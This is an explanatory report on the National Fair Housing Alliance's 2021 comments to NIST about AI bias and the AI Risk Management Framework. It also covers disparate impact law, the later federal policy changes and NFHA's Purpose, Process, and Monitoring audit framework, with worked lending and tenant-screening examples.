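# The National Fair Housing Alliance's comments to NIST on AI bias and the AI Risk Management Framework

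## What was NIST drafting, and what did NFHA send it?

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) is a US civil rights organisation that works against discrimination in housing and lending. Between 2021 and 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, produced a publication on bias in AI systems and the broader AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), whose version 1.0 appeared in January 2023. NFHA wanted NIST to tell the makers and users of AI systems to test them for unlawful discrimination. It made that case on 10 September 2021 in a letter co-signed by 32 other organisations and in a shorter set of its own technical comments. Both responded to the publication on bias, although NFHA later described them as responses to the AI RMF. This difference matters when assessing NFHA's influence on the framework.

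### A civil rights group and a standards agency

NFHA is the trade association for fair housing groups across the country and has more than 170 member organisations, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Tech Equity Initiative Impact Statement* (2022). Together with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), several NFHA members and others, it brought legal challenges against Facebook for letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit choose their audiences by race, national origin and gender. Facebook changed its advertising system as a result.

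NFHA's interest in AI follows from that work, because lenders, landlords and insurers use software to score applicants. It set up a Tech Equity Initiative under the data scientist Michael Akinwumi to deal with the consequences. In the impact statement, NFHA cites research in which mortgage lenders were 80 percent more likely to deny Black applicants than white ones. That figure describes lenders' decisions overall and does not separate out the effect of software.

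NIST works on measurement, standards and test methods, and does not enforce civil rights law. Congress directed it to work with public and private partners to develop the AI RMF as a voluntary framework. In its Federal Register notice (2021), NIST promised a catalogue of outcomes and approaches that organisations could adopt as they chose, rather than uniform requirements. It also wanted the framework to be "law- and regulation-agnostic", so that organisations could use it under any legal regime.

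Such a framework cannot require a lender to test a credit model, fine a lender that refuses, or settle whether a model breaks the law. Anti-discrimination statutes bind the lender either way. But voluntary guidance can set common terms and methods, which regulators, auditors and buyers may then adopt. The US Chamber of Commerce made this point in comments that NIST published on the bias draft, noting that NIST had helped drive the adoption of cybersecurity standards across the federal government. A NIST definition of discrimination testing could therefore have been influential without being legally binding. However, the promise of neutrality between legal regimes weakened NFHA's case from the start, because the tests it wanted come from particular American statutes. The same notice did list fairness and the mitigation of harmful bias among the framework's concerns, which gave NFHA a basis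 for raising the subject.

### The law behind the request

The September 2021 letter (the coalition letter) briefly summarizes discrimination law as its signatories understood it at the time, drawing mainly on two federal statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers nearly all lending, including business loans, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing, including mortgages. Both forbid discrimination based on traits such as race, national origin, religion and sex. A group defined by such a trait is called a protected class.

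Disparate treatment means treating people differently, explicitly or intentionally, because of a protected trait. A credit model that uses an applicant's race as an input is a clear example. The coalition said the ban on disparate treatment also covers close stand-ins for race, such as a zip code.

Disparate impact does not require intent to discriminate. A rule that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected class is unlawful if it serves no legitimate interest, or if it serves one but is not the least discriminatory way to do so. The second condition is the reason to search for a less discriminatory alternative, which is a different model or policy that serves the same purpose with less disparate impact.

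To illustrate the steps, suppose a mortgage lender's software charges more to borrowers who compare few offers. The rule doesn't mention race, but Black and Latino borrowers may compare fewer offers because, as the coalition pointed out, they disproportionately live where mainstream credit is scarce. They would then pay more even though they are no more likely to default. A reviewer would first measure the price gap, then ask what business need the shopping variable serves, and then look for a version of the model that performs about as well with a smaller gap.

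That exercise requires data on traits that the lender may not use in its decisions. The coalition held that race generally should not be used in the model but must be available for testing the results. The Chamber of Commerce replied, in effect, that many firms do not hold such data, and asked NIST what it would reasonably expect of them.

NIST's draft used a different definition of bias, which it attributed to the International Organization for Standardization: "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". On that definition, a model that faithfully reproduces an unequal market may have no bias, although it could still fail a disparate impact test. Kathy Rondon, a data governance professional, argued in her own comments to NIST that accuracy is a poor defence where the truth is itself discriminatory. Two other commenters could not find the wording in the standard that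 NIST had cited.

### Two documents on two schedules

On 22 June 2021, NIST issued a draft of Special Publication 1270, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias within Artificial Intelligence* (the bias proposal). NIST divided the life of an AI system into pre-design, design and development, and deployment, and looked for where bias could enter at each stage. It aimed to manage and reduce bias, not to reach zero risk, and wanted techniques that would work in any industry. When it announced the draft, NIST spoke of developing voluntary standards by consensus. It later extended the comment deadline from 5 August to 10 September.

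Several groups criticized the general approach. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told NIST that a method that ignores context is inadequate where anti-discrimination law applies, as in financial services. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against police surveillance, wanted developers to abandon some systems. The Chamber of Commerce noted that financial firms must already follow fair lending rules and asked NIST to stay consistent with them. NFHA and its partners also based their comments on the existing rules, but they wanted NIST to include discrimination testing in its own guidance.

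NIST developed the AI RMF alongside this work, on a longer schedule. NIST (2025) gives exact dates for the concept paper and the two drafts, and NIST (2021), a running page about the framework's development, gives the dates of three workshops. Comments on the first draft were due on 29 April 2022, according to NIST, and comments on the second were due on 29 September, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*.

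| Date | Bias proposal | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2021 | Draft | |
| 29 July 2021 | | Request for information |
| 10 September 2021 | Comments close; date of the coalition letter | |
| 19–21 October 2021 | | First workshop |
| 13 December 2021 | | Concept paper |
| 17 March 2022 | Final version, in the same week | First draft |
| 29–31 March 2022 | | Second workshop |
| 18 August 2022 | | Second draft |
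| 18–19 October 2022 | | Third workshop |
| January 2023 | | Version 1.0 |

The two projects were connected in several ways, so comments on one could easily be mistaken for comments on the other. NIST had announced in the bias proposal that it would go on to develop a risk-based framework. It released the first AI RMF draft and the final bias publication together, and at the same time set aside the third day of the March workshop for harmful bias. Workday, a business software company, called the bias proposal an important contribution to the AI RMF.

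NIST nevertheless kept comments on the bias proposal separate from those on the AI RMF request for information, with an email address and a published list for each. Organisations that wanted to comment on both wrote twice, and Workday, the Chamber of Commerce and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project appear on both lists.

### What NFHA filed

NFHA's two entries are on the bias list. Comment 42 in NIST's published table is the coalition letter, listed under Maureen Yap, senior counsel at NFHA. The letter's subject line refers to Special Publication 1270. Its only named contacts are Yap and Akinwumi, which suggests that NFHA led the effort. In July 2021 NFHA had taken a primary role in writing a similar response on AI to the federal financial regulators, which, unlike NIST, supervise banks. That effort was larger, with 44 organisations signing the response, and the coalition recommended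 it to NIST.

Comment 39 is NFHA's own, filed by Akinwumi. It makes 13 points, 12 of them keyed to numbered lines of the draft, and ends with the complaint that the proposal lacks actionable steps for finding or mitigating bias. This is very probably the document that NFHA calls its technical response. NFHA's press release of 13 September 2021, *Leading Civil Rights, Consumer, and Technology Advocates Urge NIST to Promote Equitable Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a separate letter on the technical aspects of the bias proposal. The letter's file name includes the publication number 1270 and the date 10 September. The match is an inference from sender, subject and date, but NIST's list contains no other candidate.

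The letter has 33 signatories, including NFHA, and NIST's table lists the same 33 names. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported 34 in *Civil rights organizations want nondiscrimination steps laid out in NIST's AI guidance*. The extra one probably comes from the press release, where NFHA split the Metropolitan Interfaith Council on Affordable Housing across two bullet points. FedScoop also named the NAACP as a signatory, but the signature belongs to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a separate organisation.

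Eleven of the 33 organizations have "Fair Housing" in their names. Most of these are local or regional groups, in Northern California, Indiana, Alabama, Michigan, Louisiana, Texas and elsewhere. The 33 also include national consumer and civil rights groups, such as the National Consumer Law Center and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Few are technology organizations, and the obvious ones are AI Blindspot and SolasAI.

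### The missing AI RMF comments

NFHA's November 2022 impact statement lists a response and a technical response to NIST's "Risk Management Framework for AI", but both entries link to the September 2021 comments on the bias proposal. This looks like loose labelling, since NFHA had named the right document in its press release a year earlier. Anyone relying on the impact statement alone would credit NFHA with two submissions on the AI RMF that it does not appear to have made.

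NFHA is not among the 106 responses in NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. NIST had originally asked for responses by 19 August 2021, but its list includes many dated 15 September, five days after the coalition letter, so a missed deadline does not explain NFHA's absence. Rondon, who had commented on the bias proposal, has an entry dated 10 September, the same day as the letter.

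NFHA is also missing from the lists for the next two rounds, NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) and *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*. None of the other 32 signatories appears on any of the three lists. Some advocacy groups did take part. The racial justice organisation Color of Change answered the request for information, and the ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center commented on the second draft.

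NFHA may have contributed in ways these lists don't show. Filings are generally listed under the organisation that sent them, so NFHA could have co-signed a letter listed under another name. NIST (2021) took feedback on the concept paper by email until 25 January 2022, and there appears to be no public list of what it received. Lists of written comments also don't show who spoke at a workshop or met NIST's staff. FedScoop reported that people could save their feedback on the second draft for the October workshop.

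NFHA's own inventory is better evidence of its written submissions. It dates from after the last comment deadline and lists eight items, including papers, comment letters and congressional testimony. Only the two from September 2021 went to NIST. The inventory might omit a letter that NFHA co-signed, but it would almost certainly include any comments NFHA had submitted on its own about the AI RMF.

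NFHA wrote to NIST again after the framework was released. *Civil Rights Standards are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026) describes a letter to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was preparing voluntary practices for evaluating language models. NFHA and its co-signers, this time including the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked NIST to make testing for disparate treatment and disparate impact an explicit requirement of AI evaluation frameworks.

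## What did NFHA ask NIST to recommend?

The coalition letter ends with 12 recommendations to NIST, five on the content of the bias proposal and seven on how NIST works. Most of the detail is in one recommendation, which asks for a policy statement with eight elements. The third element would set standards for discrimination risk assessments, which are documented, independent tests of an AI system for discrimination.

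### How past policy enters a model

The coalition's argument starts in the 1930s, when the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, mapped neighbourhoods by desirability. It treated race as a fundamental factor and shaded communities of colour red as "hazardous". According to the coalition, the Federal Housing Administration then used the maps to decide which mortgages to insure, spreading a false link between race and risk through the housing market. The resulting gaps in wealth and home ownership persist. A model trained on this market's records can learn the same link, even if its inputs don't include an applicant's race.

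Some people have no credit record because payday lenders and cheque cashers often do not report payments to credit bureaus. People of colour use these services disproportionately, so Black and Latino Americans are more likely than white or Asian Americans to have no usable credit score.

Property values can also reflect past discrimination. The coalition cited a 2018 Brookings Institution study in which appraisals were 23 percent lower in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones, after controlling for the home's features and local amenities. Differences that the researchers did not measure could explain part of the gap, and the coalition said only that the gap raised questions about using appraisal data.

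The coalition described how an advertising system could create a pattern of its own, though it did not present this as a documented case. If an advertisement shows a man, the system may deliver it mostly to men, count their clicks as evidence that women are not interested, and show it to even fewer women. Women may then never see an offer of credit.

Adding new data does not always help. The coalition saw bank account records as promising because they show how a particular borrower handles money. It was wary of online searches, social media history and colleges attended, which can stand in for protected traits and are hard for an applicant to correct.

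The coalition argued that civil rights law already provided tests for finding these problems, so NIST would not have to invent one. Lenders with good compliance programmes already applied these tests to their models. As an example, the coalition cited an independent monitor's 2021 report on the lending model of Upstart, an online lender. But it conceded that more guidance was needed to make testing consistent. Nearly all its detailed examples came from housing and credit, and although it said its recommendations applied to other industries, it did not show how.

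### A wider meaning for "model risk"

The coalition called for a change to the definition of "model risk" and described this as its most important request. The term is used in banking for the harm that a wrong or misused model can cause. In 2011 guidance, US bank regulators gave financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation as examples, all of which are harms to the bank. A model also harms creditworthy applicants when it rejects them, but the bank may never notice, and a discriminatory model can be profitable.

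The coalition wanted NIST to define model risk to include "discriminatory or inequitable outcomes" for consumers. To control model risk, banks already validate and document their models and have independent staff challenge them. Under the wider definition, those staff would also have to check a model for discrimination before approving it. In a National Fair Housing Alliance statement issued with the letter, Akinwumi said that AI risk analysis should work "hand in hand with discrimination risk analysis".

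The coalition cited the European Union's draft AI regulation of April 2021 as a precedent. In it, the European Commission classed systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk because they affect access to housing and other essentials and can perpetuate discrimination.

The word "inequitable" took the request beyond existing law. The coalition used "equitable" for systems that promote equitable outcomes, particularly those that address historical discrimination. Disparate impact has an established legal test, but the coalition offered no comparable test for inequity, so a bank would have known roughly how to comply with only the disparate impact part of the definition.

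### The discrimination risk assessment

The assessment would cover a model's conception, design, implementation and use. Different problems can show up at each stage: a reviewer can spot groups missing from the data before anyone builds the model, but a feedback loop appears only once people use the model.

The assessor would record any testing done and the less discriminatory alternatives the organisation had considered. This would stop a lender from finding a disparity, offering a business reason for it and going no further. The record would also describe the training data, the steps taken to make it representative and accurate, the attributes in the model and the outcome it predicts. The outcome matters because a lender may choose the wrong one to predict, such as profit instead of the risk of default.

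Independent internal staff or a third party would carry out the assessment. The coalition took this standard from the 2011 bank guidance, under which the people who validate a model should have no stake in the result. The standard is weaker than the one in the New York bill that the coalition recommended to NIST as a useful example. That bill would require a government agency to hire a neutral third party, release the assessment and hold a public hearing.

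Three other parts of the policy statement would make the assessment useful to outsiders. Organisations would keep the data and code that a later reviewer needs. They would make their systems explainable enough for regulators, advocates, consumers and auditors to understand the decisions. The coalition set no standard for either kind of explanation, although a rejected applicant wants the reason for one decision and an auditor wants to know how the whole model behaves. The public would also have access, "to the maximum extent possible", to details of how an organisation uses AI, its assessments and any regulatory reviews.

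The coalition expected publication to help people bringing lawsuits and outside auditors, who could extend regulators' limited resources. The risk of lawsuits gives firms a reason to avoid looking closely for problems, because an honest assessment could become evidence against the firm that commissioned it. The coalition proposed no protection for firms that find and fix problems.

### Choosing between two models

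In a hypothetical example of the central part of the assessment, a lender tests two credit models on the same 2,000 applications, half from white applicants and half from Black applicants. Neither model uses race or a close proxy for it. Model B predicts defaults slightly less accurately than Model A.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
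| Model A | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Model B | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.86 |

In the first step of the legal test, the reviewer asks whether a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected class. Model A rejects 58 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants, so there is a disparity to examine. The reviewer then asks whether the model serves a legitimate interest. Avoiding defaults is one, provided that Model A does predict them. The third step is to ask whether the lender could serve that interest with less harm. Model B approves 80 more Black applicants and 20 fewer white applicants, which cuts the gap in rejection rates from 18 percentage points to 8. Model A is hard to defend if Model B's lower accuracy costs the lender little, but if it leads to many more defaults, the lender can argue that Model B does not adequately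 serve its interest in avoiding them.

The coalition set no numerical threshold for the disparity and did not say how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce it, though many real disputes would depend on those two numbers. A rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, which would flag only one of these two models, but the coalition did not adopt it. It spoke of reducing disparate impact "while maintaining model performance", and a lender that read those words strictly could reject Model B for any loss of accuracy.

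The lender could not complete the table without knowing or estimating applicants' race. The coalition therefore opposed using protected traits as inputs but wanted them available for testing. Using race as an input would be disparate treatment, but leaving it out does not remove its influence, because other variables can carry the same information. A reviewer can see that effect only by comparing results by group. Scoring and testing are not fully separate, however, because the reviewer's findings affect which model the lender adopts.

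Finding a Model B may also be difficult in practice. In 2022 the National Fair Housing Alliance reported on nine open-source fairness toolkits, three of which it had studied in depth using federal mortgage data. The tools could search for less discriminatory alternatives, but each could optimize for only one objective at a time. A lender could look for a model that helped Black applicants, but would have to check the effects on Latino applicants and on accuracy separately. NFHA also said that none of the tools used disparate impact as a fairness measure. It presumably meant the full legal test, since such toolkits commonly compare outcomes between groups.

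### What regulators and NIST would do

The coalition wanted the organisations that build and use AI to be mainly responsible for the assessment. It also wanted them to hire diverse staff, give everyone involved regular civil rights training and share as much as possible about their systems with the public.

NFHA wanted regulators to do their own testing for disparate impact and less discriminatory alternatives, to check that training data was representative, and to make sure that models were explainable and predicted valid outcomes. It also said federal agencies should require the organisations they regulate to submit their self-assessments routinely.

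The coalition asked NIST to state that regulators would do these things, though NIST had no power to commit them. The coalition even suggested that NIST's action plan might include a proposed regulation. NFHA and its partners had written to the financial regulators in July and may have carried over some language that suited those agencies. A more realistic request would have been a testing method that regulators could choose to adopt.

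Most of the requests about NIST's own conduct were within its power. The coalition asked NIST to publish an action plan immediately, stay in contact with civil rights groups and affected communities, train its staff in civil rights, employ a more diverse team on AI, and share its methods and data. It also asked NIST to hire civil rights specialists who could advise organisations and review their assessments, although reviewing them would have moved NIST towards supervision. The coalition also proposed joint research with lenders and advocates on how AI models affect fair lending. NIST's 2019 study of how race, age and sex affect face recognition software was a precedent for such research.

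### Objections from other commenters

The coalition largely assumed that lenders would use software to score applicants, and asked how they could do so lawfully. Other groups questioned whether organisations should build some systems at all. The *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021), sent that August, told NIST that technical safeguards could not fully remove the risk of bias. Its main examples came from policing. It said that officers in many cities edit images before running a face recognition search, which adds bias that a review of the algorithm would miss. It also argued that better sampling cannot repair crime data, because no unbiased dataset of American policing exists. Brooklyn Defender Services (2021), writing with other public defenders and advocates, opposed publication of NIST's draft altogether.

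This objection is stronger for policing than for lending. Arrest records partly reflect where the police chose to look, whereas a lender can observe whether its borrowers repay. But the lender can't observe whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and the coalition's own examples show that housing data has similar flaws. The twenty organisations accepted that technical fixes were important. The disagreement was mainly about what should come first, and the coalition never listed abandoning a system among the possible results of an assessment.

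The ACLU (2021) combined the two positions: it wanted NIST to mark the points where developers could stop work on a harmful tool, and it also asked for testing at every stage. Parts of its request match the coalition's almost word for word, which suggests shared drafting or a common source. But the ACLU wanted organisations to adopt less discriminatory alternatives, while the coalition's documentation standard required only a record of the alternatives considered.

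The coalition asked NIST to recommend fair outcomes for "all end users of AI systems". The ACLU also pointed out a flaw in this wording, since the end user of a credit model may be the lender. The coalition clearly meant to protect applicants, the people the model affects.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) wanted NIST to remedy the draft's neglect of context by telling readers to combine the document with field-specific methods and by giving examples of uses that might break anti-discrimination law. This helps the coalition's case, because fair lending analysis is a field-specific method. It also weakens the coalition's claim that its recommendations would apply to any industry, since the legal test differs between fields.

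The Center for Democracy & Technology added that audits are not enough on their own. Communities that have suffered from biased systems may not trust an expert's approval, so it wanted every AI system to include explanations they could evaluate for themselves and a way to dispute decisions. The coalition mentioned complaint handling as part of a good compliance programme but left it out of its recommendations. A rejected applicant might learn from a published assessment that Model A produces unequal results, but the assessment would not get the application reconsidered.

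### Disparate impact policy since 2025

The coalition relied on the law as it stood in 2021, but federal agencies have since retreated from much of it. Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which signed the coalition letter. In September 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) said it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In December, the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal funds.

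The change was still incomplete in housing in August 2026. In January, HUD had proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leaving the matter to the courts. It had issued those regulations in 2013 to formalise its reading of the act (HUD, 2026). In August, it proposed similar deletions from its Title VI rules and reopened the January proposal for comment (HUD, 2026). HUD cannot abolish disparate impact claims under the act by itself. NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies, notes that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the act allows them.

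The change in credit has gone further. Regulation B, the main rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had said since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rule, published a final rule on 22 April 2026 that eliminates the test from 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The bureau now holds that the act does not provide for disparate impact liability. It had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Courts may disagree with the bureau's reading, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes the outcome as unclear.

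If Model A scores mortgages, rejected applicants can still bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. If it scores credit cards or most business loans, they would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The coalition had cited three legal statements of the disparate impact test. The CFPB has removed the one in Regulation B, and HUD has proposed to remove the one in its housing regulations. The third is in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, and only Congress can repeal it. The request that regulators test for disparate impact now contradicts CFPB policy. The ban on protected traits as inputs still has a firm legal basis because disparate treatment remains unlawful. Organisations can document and explain their models with or without a disparate impact test.

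HUD's reasoning also casts doubt on the coalition's distinction between using race in a model and using it to test one. In its August notice, HUD argued that the threat of liability pushes organisations to analyse results by race and then perhaps to change them by race, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection may forbid. HUD was discussing recipients of federal funds, but its argument would also apply to a lender that chose Model B because it approved more Black applicants. Under the coalition's approach, that choice is lawful because neither model considers race and the lender applies the same model to everyone.

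The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) and other groups defended disparate impact in an October 2025 letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They argued that intent is often hidden or impossible to establish in an AI system, so a ban on intentional discrimination alone would miss much of the harm. They also called disparate impact analysis "the law of the land". The 2015 ruling supports that description for housing, but the description became much harder to defend for credit six months after the letter.

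In its March 2026 letter to NIST on evaluating language models, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) described testing several models that recommended homes to prospective buyers. It checked them for racial steering, the practice of directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. A model that shows different homes to buyers who differ only in race is treating them differently, and evidence of this does not depend on the disparate impact rules.

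## How does the Purpose, Process, and Monitoring audit work?

NFHA published the Purpose, Process, and Monitoring framework (PPM) on 17 February 2022, five months after the coalition letter and a month before NIST released the first draft of the AI RMF. PPM is a procedure for auditing software that scores or selects people in housing and lending, though Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma (2022) hoped that other fields would adopt it too. The coalition had asked NIST to define a discrimination risk assessment, and PPM is the closest NFHA came to setting out the steps of such an assessment itself.

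### Where PPM came from

Akinwumi and colleagues drew on three documents. Like NIST in its bias proposal, they looked for problems before, during and after a model's development. They took the auditor's opening questions from the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), an open standard that divides a data project into six stages, from understanding the business problem to deployment.

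The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) probably influenced PPM the most. In it, regulators told banks to start with a clear statement of purpose, check a model's "design, theory, and logic", compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it in use. PPM follows much the same order, and its description of the Process stage repeats the quoted phrase.

Akinwumi and colleagues kept a definition of "model risk" that they called consistent with the bank guidance, although the coalition had asked NIST to widen the term. They added "consumer risk" for the harm that an algorithm-based product might do to a consumer. An auditor can therefore report that a model works well for a bank and badly for applicants without first persuading the bank to change its definition of model risk.

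No available evidence shows that NFHA submitted PPM to NIST. Neither NIST's comment lists for the AI RMF nor NFHA's inventory records a submission, and NIST had stopped taking feedback on the concept paper three weeks before PPM appeared. NFHA presented PPM at a public briefing on 22 March 2022, five days after the first AI RMF draft came out. None of the six speakers in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Virtual Briefing* (2022) came from NIST, though NIST's staff may have read PPM anyway.

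### Purpose: what the system is for

Suppose a company sells landlords a score from 0 to 100 that predicts how reliable a tenant each applicant will be. Tenant-screening algorithms are common; the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2022 Tech Equity Initiative Impact Statement* cites an estimate that 90 percent of landlords use them.

The auditor first asks whose interests the score serves and how the company measures them. Landlords want the rent paid on time, and applicants want a fair chance at a home. Wrongly rejecting an applicant costs a landlord little if another is waiting, so a company that measures only landlords' losses will hardly notice the mistake.

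The auditor then examines how the company measured "reliable". It might have trained the model to predict unpaid rent or eviction filings. A filing is partly the landlord's choice, so if landlords file more readily against Black tenants, the model will learn that pattern too. Akinwumi and colleagues give a similar example from lending, where a model might minimise defaults or maximise interest or profit.

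The auditor also asks about the intended use, the measures of accuracy and fairness, and how well the data represents each protected class. If landlords reject everyone who scores below 60, the auditor asks how that cut-off affects each group. A small gap in average scores can become a large gap in rejections when many applicants from one group score just below the cut-off.

Akinwumi and colleagues accept that some systems may be too harmful to build or use, a possibility missing from the coalition's recommendations. However, they make the point only in their summary and give no test for when the harm is too great.

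They also contrast PPM with traditional fair lending analysis, which they say often focuses on individual inputs and statistical outputs. A wider audit can find problems outside the score, such as policies that an auditor who tested only a statistical model could miss. In 2024, for example, NFHA and two Pennsylvania groups filed a complaint against a tenant-screening software company over restrictions on people with housing vouchers. The settlement included correcting the policies, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026).

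### Process: how the company built it

In the Process stage, the auditor first considers the race, sex and other characteristics of the people who set the model's goals, build it and monitor it, and checks whether they are trained in fair housing, privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. NFHA reasons that diverse, well-trained teams spot problems sooner. That is plausible, but such a team can still build a discriminatory model, so the auditor has to examine the model too.

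For the data assessment, the auditor needs an imbalance report, which shows how each input is distributed across the outcomes the model predicts and across the protected classes for which data is available. A second report covers missing data. Suppose rent records are missing for 15 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Latino applicants. If the company fills every gap with a low value, the model will penalise Latino applicants for the missing records. The auditor checks the data used to train the model and the data used to test it, because a test set with few Latino applicants could hide the problem.

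The model assessment covers the training algorithm, its settings and any fairness constraint. A fairness constraint limits differences between groups, and developers can build it into the model or apply it to the model's results. The auditor also reviews the company's tests for proxies. Akinwumi and colleagues do not prescribe a test, but a common one is to predict applicants' race from the model's inputs. If the inputs predict race well, the model could be using race indirectly.

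The auditor also requests any information showing that the company chose the least discriminatory model that meets its design objective. This goes further than the record of alternatives that the coalition had requested. But the company sets the design objective, and an objective of maximum accuracy would rule out most alternatives. No one can prove that a model is the least discriminatory, because the number of possible models has no practical limit, so the company can only show how widely it searched. By August 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance was describing this part of PPM more strongly, as "ensuring" that the selected model is the least discriminatory alternative.

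In the outcome assessment, the auditor compares the finished model with the goals set at the start. Accuracy and fairness should be similar on the training and test data, and should hold up under unusual conditions, such as a sudden rise in rents. Akinwumi and colleagues suggest concentrating on the top and bottom tenths of predictions and reviewing explanations for a sample that includes every racial group. Checking extreme scores is a good way to find strange reasoning, but it can miss close decisions. For example, if landlords reject the lowest-scoring 40 percent, the applicants who narrowly miss out are in neither tenth.

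Finally, the auditor records the model's assumptions and limits, including uses the company did not design it for. For example, a landlord might use the score to set deposits or apply a model trained on large city apartment blocks to rural houses.

### Monitoring: what changes after launch

Once landlords are using the score, the auditor compares live data with the training data. This includes checking whether the same information is missing from both and whether the company still fills gaps in the same way. The results help the company decide whether to retrain, patch or retire the model.

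Akinwumi and colleagues name the population stability index as one way to measure a change in the distribution of scores, but do not give its formula. To calculate it, the auditor divides the scores into bands, known as bins, and finds the share of people in each:

PSI = sum over bins of (live share − training share) × ln(live share / training share)

The index is zero when the shares match. Both factors in each term have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one band cannot cancel out a fall in another. Credit modellers commonly treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift.

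In a hypothetical example, every group in the training data has the same distribution of scores. After launch, the scores of a minority group that makes up a tenth of applicants fall sharply, while the distribution for everyone else stays the same.

| Score band | Training share | Live share, all applicants | Live share, minority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
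| High | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| **Index** | | **about 0.004** | **about 0.46** |

For the minority group, the three bands contribute 0.208, 0.029 and 0.220. The group's index is about a hundred times the pooled index, which is too low to raise concern. When the groups are pooled, the large majority dilutes the minority group's change before the auditor applies the formula.

This is why the auditor also compares fairness measures by protected class before and after launch. If landlords reject the low band, the overall rejection rate rises only from 30 to 33 percent, but the minority group's rate doubles from 30 to 60 percent. The group's approval rate, which had equaled everyone else's, falls to 0.57 times theirs.

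Calculating the index separately for each group would help, although small groups give noisy results. With only 20 live applicants in the group, chance alone would produce an average index of roughly 0.1 in this example. The index also cannot show whether scores fell because of, say, a faulty data feed or a real change in who is applying. It would be zero for a model that discriminated from the start and continued in exactly the same way.

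The rest of the Monitoring stage concerns attacks on the system. In a membership inference attack, an attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data, which may help them guess how the company classified that person. The auditor checks for defences such as differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise so that results reveal little about any individual. The noise can reduce accuracy most for small groups, and Akinwumi and colleagues do not discuss this conflict with fairness.

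### Decisions left to the auditor

Akinwumi and colleagues set no limits for the stability index, disparities between groups, or the accuracy a company should give up to reduce those disparities. They warn about "statistically significant" differences in missing data, but significance depends heavily on sample size, so a large company will find trivial differences significant and a small one may miss serious ones. The 2011 bank guidance gave no numbers either, but it referred to thresholds that banks had set in advance. A PPM auditor could ask a company to set its limits at the Purpose stage, before anyone knows which ones the model will pass.

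The choice of fairness measure matters just as much. Suppose 10 in every 100 applicants from one group would fall behind on rent, and 20 in every 100 from another. A perfect predictor would approve 90 from the first group and 80 from the second. To approve 80 from each, the landlord would have to reject 10 people from the first group who would have paid. The auditor has to know which measure the company chose and why. Akinwumi and colleagues mention disparate impact as one thing to measure, but acknowledge that existing tools use different fairness metrics and that researchers still need to establish which suit housing and lending.

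Much of the audit also depends on "available" data about protected classes. Mortgage lenders often have this data because federal law requires many of them to report applicants' race and sex. Landlords face no comparable general requirement. The screening company could estimate race from names and addresses, but PPM has no instructions for doing this or for handling errors in the estimates.

NFHA offered PPM to regulators, businesses, researchers and civil rights groups, which have very different access to a company's systems. A regulator may be able to demand training data and model settings, while a civil rights group usually needs the company's cooperation or a court order. The company's own staff have full access but also a stake in the result. Akinwumi and colleagues do not require an independent auditor or a published report, though both appear in the coalition letter.

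### An audit with pass criteria

Staff of BABL AI, a company that sells audits, proposed a more formal method in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). In their "criterion audit", an independent auditor checks a system against a public list of conditions drawn from a law or standard. They wrote 14 main criteria for New York City's law on hiring software, which requires a bias audit within the year before an employer uses a tool.

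| | PPM | Criterion audit for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | No independence rule | Must be independent |
| Disparity between groups | No threshold | Company must justify a ratio below 0.8 |
| Estimated race or sex | No instructions | Company must justify the method and account for its errors |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Auditor requests evidence | No criterion |
| Changes after launch | Auditor compares live and training data | Company normally needs a disparity analysis less than a year old |
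| Result | Recommendations | Published pass or fail |

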